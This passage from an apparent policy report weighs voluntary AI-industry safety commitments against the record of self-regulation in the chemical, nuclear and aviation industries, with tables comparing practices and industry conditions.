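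Some of these assumptions fit frontier AI well. Safety work does take time, and Anthropic's fear that the least careful developer will set the pace is the model's central mechanism. Other assumptions fit badly:

- There is no binding punishment. Existing pledges between companies and governments mostly state no penalty, and nobody can slow down a company that breaks one.
- The prize is shared more widely. Several companies sell frontier models at the same time, so a developer that comes second still earns a lot. This makes caution cheaper than in the model.
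- The developers are not equals. Karnofsky doubts that companies now face a prisoner's dilemma at all, because some that are close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. A company like that may not want mutual restraint even if it could have it.
- Disaster hurts more than the careless developer. In the model, a developer that cuts corners loses only its own gains, but a real catastrophe could kill people who had no part in the race.

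The last difference matters most. In the model, developers facing a 30% risk are right not to sign, because they gain more from speed than they themselves lose. They would make the same choice if most of the damage fell on the public, and it would then be a terrible one. Voluntary agreements can solve the problem developers pose to each other, but give them no reason to count harm to anyone else.

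### What one company can keep up alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) sorts his proposals by how many others have to take part. He committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's, regardless of what other companies did. Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress would need other developers in democratic countries to take part, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The broadest proposal would also need agreement with authoritarian governments.

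The table applies a similar test to particular practices. The entries are rough judgements.

| Practice | What it costs a company that acts alone | Does it still work if rivals don't follow? | Can one company keep it up? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk reports and system cards | Staff time and some secrets | Yes, readers still learn about that company | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Little | Yes | Yes |
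| Embedded evaluators | Staff time and a risk of leaks | Yes, for that company's models | Yes |
| Filters against biological misuse | Computing costs and some annoyed customers | Partly, since a refused user can try another model | Yes |
| A wait of two weeks | A small part of its lead | Barely | Yes |
| Security against the most capable states | Possibly years of slower research | Partly, since a thief can go to another developer | Probably not |
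| A long pause | Its lead, and perhaps its investors | Only if it has a long lead or persuades others | No |

A voluntary practice can survive competition without protecting the public. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 filters voluntarily at what it considered a reasonable cost, so they survived competition. But anyone blocked by those filters can turn to a less protected model that is just as capable of helping them, so the public is only as safe from this misuse as the least protected capable model allows.

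A nonbinding goal can also survive competition. Anthropic's roadmap set a goal of building, by January 2027, a system that found ways around its biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic assessed its own work, and competition threatens this kind of goal least because it helped the company protect its own products without delaying a model.

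Competition can help spread a practice that attracts staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down. He writes that after a few did, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He has an incentive to believe this about his own company and gives no examples, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits can see and that don't delay a rival's next model.

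Companies could use the practices they can sustain alone to prepare for those they can't sustain alone. If evaluators worked inside every frontier developer, they could report whether a company had stopped a training run. Anthropic named this kind of verification in June as a condition for any pause. The reports would give each company a reason to believe its rivals' promises. Evaluators at only one developer can't provide that assurance, however good their access, because the developer needs to know what the others are doing.

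## What self-regulation did in other industries

American utilities have let engineers from other utilities inspect their nuclear plants since the early 1980s, much as evaluators might one day work inside every frontier AI developer. Chemical companies and airlines have also regulated themselves. Researchers have had decades to measure the results in these industries, whereas the oldest AI safety framework dates from 2023.

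### Chemical companies without outside checks

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the whole chemical industry, because most of the public didn't distinguish one company from another. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in 1989 by requiring every member to adopt a programme called Responsible Care. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. Using less paper in its offices was enough for a company to meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Frontier developers have similar freedom when they choose the thresholds in their safety frameworks.

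In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business, so that members wouldn't look dirtier just because they ran bigger plants.

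Members polluted more than expected and improved more slowly than non-members. The industry began to improve faster after 1990, but members kept to their old pace. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics. However, that test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The study is therefore good evidence that membership didn't help, but weak evidence that it did harm.

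King and Lenox blame opportunism. Large, well-known companies joined because they had a reputation to protect. Dirty companies also had a reason to join, since membership made them look like everyone else. The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members received the reward (r in the adoption condition) whether or not they did the work, because the chance of exposure (q) was close to zero.

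The leading chemical companies got others to adopt their programme, but adopting it didn't make the others cleaner. This weakens the view that one careful company can lead the rest.

### What outside certification changed

The association added checks gradually. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that members could volunteer for a peer review from 1996. From 2005, every member had to hire an accredited auditor to examine its headquarters and a sample of its plants, and had to renew its certificate every three years.

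Two studies compared members with non-members before and after this change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), the published successor to that draft, covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare, so their study could have missed a modest improvement.

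The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but not how much it emitted. However, Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, the environmental standard this certificate was modelled on, that both found certified plants cut pollution more than others did. This certificate's record should still worry anyone relying on the White House accord, whose auditors will also check whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

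Meanwhile, the share of the original Responsible Care activities covered by government rules rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002. Nobody has shown that the voluntary programme caused this codification.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes results. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants were down 6% since 2017. The 2024 edition reported that they were up 2% since 2017, while the number of plants reporting them had grown by 14%. Neither emissions figure compares members with other companies, and both depend partly on which plants report.

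### Pollution that disappeared on paper

The same problem affects the Toxics Release Inventory, the public database that King and Lenox used. Congress created it in 1986, partly in response to Bhopal. Plants must report how much of each listed chemical they release, but the inventory sets no limit on the amount. Supporters of public scoring treat it as the classic example because reported releases fell quickly. In the chemical industry, toxicity-weighted emissions dropped by nearly half between 1987 and 1996.

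Researchers dispute how much of the fall was real. A plant has to report a chemical only if it makes or processes 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. If a plant that uses 10,100 pounds and releases 1,000 of them cuts its use to 9,900 pounds and its releases to 980, it would no longer have to report. The inventory would then show a reduction of 1,000 pounds, although the plant had released only 20 pounds less.

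The economist Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this effect could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Plants may also estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a plant can report a reduction just by changing its formula. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from air monitors and found that large reported drops didn't always show up in the air. Other laws, such as the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, caused some of the real decline.

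The inventory still offers some support for public scoring. Companies disliked appearing on lists of the worst polluters, and some made real cuts in their emissions. But the law required every large plant to report the same quantities in the same units, and outsiders could check some of the figures against air measurements. AI scorecards have no comparably simple unit of risk, and they depend on companies answering voluntarily.

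### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

The best case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business.

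The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities. They spend a couple of weeks watching operators at work, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but holds a meeting to show chief executives how their plants compare with everyone else's. The executives must attend, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of one large utility told the magazine that he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units, but knew less about two of his coal units.

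A bad rating can also cost a utility money, because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes INPO's findings into account. The blogger Jack Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. He adds that the plants effectively insure one another under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, because each operator has to contribute if a disaster at another plant exceeds that plant's own cover.

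INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. INPO has needed the NRC's help. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. The NRC shut the plant down in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then pressured the utility's board, and the utility's top executives left.

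INPO appears to have worked. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites MIT researchers who modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

But this evidence is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care in one way. Every utility joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor vessel's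 lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

Safer operation was also unusually profitable. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a utility's own benefit b from preventing one is large. For an AI company, preventing shutdowns is much more like making a model more reliable than like halting its development.

INPO's record supports the views that favour insurance and law, and shows that conditional adoption can work when each company can check on the others. It also supports outside review of the kind METR does, provided that someone can act on the findings. It is evidence against the idea that every review must be public, since executives accepted harsh criticism partly because it stayed private. That secrecy would be harder to justify in AI, where no regulator as strong as the NRC backs the reviewers.

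### Airlines that share their mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their approach instructions, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA has run it since 1976, so people send their reports to an agency that can't punish them. NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. Someone who reports an unintended violation within ten days generally escapes a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

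In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study accident data together and agree on the most useful fixes. They aimed to cut the risk of dying on an American commercial flight by 80% within ten years. The FAA reports that the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and attributes this partly to the team and partly to newer aircraft and regulation. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) emphasises that the airlines agreed not to compete on safety.

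Collecting reports isn't enough, though. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA already had data on more than 15,000 cases since October 2021 in which a helicopter and an airliner had come too close near that airport, but nobody had acted on the pattern.

The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposes a similar confidential database for AI staff, and the Frontier Model Forum also cites aviation and nuclear power as models for sharing information. The White House task force has instead begun by warning companies that it won't tolerate late reports. Penalties for hiding an incident are reasonable, but airline pilots also get protection from penalties when they come forward. An AI engineer who reports a near miss gets no comparable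 protection.

Aviation best supports the view that governments can broker cooperation. The government brought competitors together and offered them leniency in exchange for information. But airlines already needed government certificates to fly, so none of them could have avoided oversight by refusing to take part.

### Promises made under threat

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, give a reason to be cautious about threatening companies until they promise to behave. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and asked which of the plants that had committed to policing themselves went on to comply better.

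Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the plants had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings are compatible because regular inspections hold a willing company to its commitment, while a company that commits only to escape punishment may do no more than it must. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

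If AI companies behave the same way, voluntary pledges will bring the least improvement at the companies with the worst conduct. The White House accord could make more difference at xAI than at Anthropic, but xAI may be less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel's findings are the best evidence here for backing promises with law, especially with routine inspection.

### How closely frontier AI resembles these industries

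Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry bodies were key to safety in aviation and nuclear power and could serve AI well too, though they address some of their recommendations to regulators. Mitch and colleagues found that four elements mattered in the seven security regimes they reviewed: capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. When any of these was weak, fewer companies complied. INPO has all four, if we count its insurer and the NRC. Responsible Care began with little verification or enforcement, and certification added verification only of management systems.

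The table compares the conditions behind these results. The entries for AI are rough judgements.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of companies | A few dozen utilities | About 1,500, with up to 160 members | About ten |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Strong after a catastrophe, weak after a scandal |
| Agreed measures | Unplanned shutdowns, among others | Pounds released, with gaps | None for the most serious risks |
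| Regulator | Can close a plant | Limits some emissions | Can fine companies in the EU, but weak in the US |
| Shared insurance | A mutual and pooled liability | Not part of the programme | None |
| Competition | Weak | Strong | Intense |
| Technical change | Slow | Fairly slow | New models every few months |

AI's main advantage is its small number of companies. Ten chief executives can meet in one room, and each would notice if another stayed away. But a small group can grow, which is now a difficulty for INPO. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. The startups haven't lived through an accident like Three Mile Island, and some see INPO as more red tape. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer plant inspections, which Nieh justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. A future AI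 body could have the same trouble with a new developer that thinks the body's rules suit only the older companies.

Shared reputation gives AI companies less reason to cooperate than many comparisons with other industries suggest. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry's reputation. That seems right for a disaster with many deaths, since Germany decided to abandon nuclear power after an accident in Japan. But when OpenAI's Pentagon agreement angered users in 2026, many of them switched to Claude. A developer can gain customers from a rival's scandal, so it has less reason to help that rival behave well.

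Competition may be the most important difference between nuclear utilities and AI companies. When the utilities founded INPO, most had a regional monopoly and could pass their costs on to customers, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run safer plants. AI companies sell to the same customers and guard their methods closely. Trout also describes a race for market share that pulls research money away from safety.

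Measurement is another obstacle. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal to borrow a principle from nuclear regulation and make developers demonstrate that certain risks stay below preset thresholds. That requires a measure that everyone accepts. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that what to measure is more contested in AI than in aviation or clinical research, and that models change so fast that pre-release tests have to keep changing too. An INPO for AI would probably have to start with security and procedures, which inspectors can already check.

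### Whether oversight has to wait for a disaster

INPO, Responsible Care and the pilots' reporting system all followed fatal accidents or a near-catastrophe. Similarly, *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that American drug companies could sell new medicines without approval until a 1937 preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. If AI follows this pattern, companies will adopt the most demanding practices only after an accident has made b and r much larger.

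Early aviation is a partial exception. Industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some certification mandatory, because they believed aircraft would never reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards. Regulation became much stricter after later accidents, including a collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

Like the airlines of the 1920s, OpenAI and Anthropic now ask Congress for federal rules, but the airlines had a stronger motive. They couldn't fill their seats while people were afraid to fly, whereas AI companies have found plenty of customers without a federal safety law.
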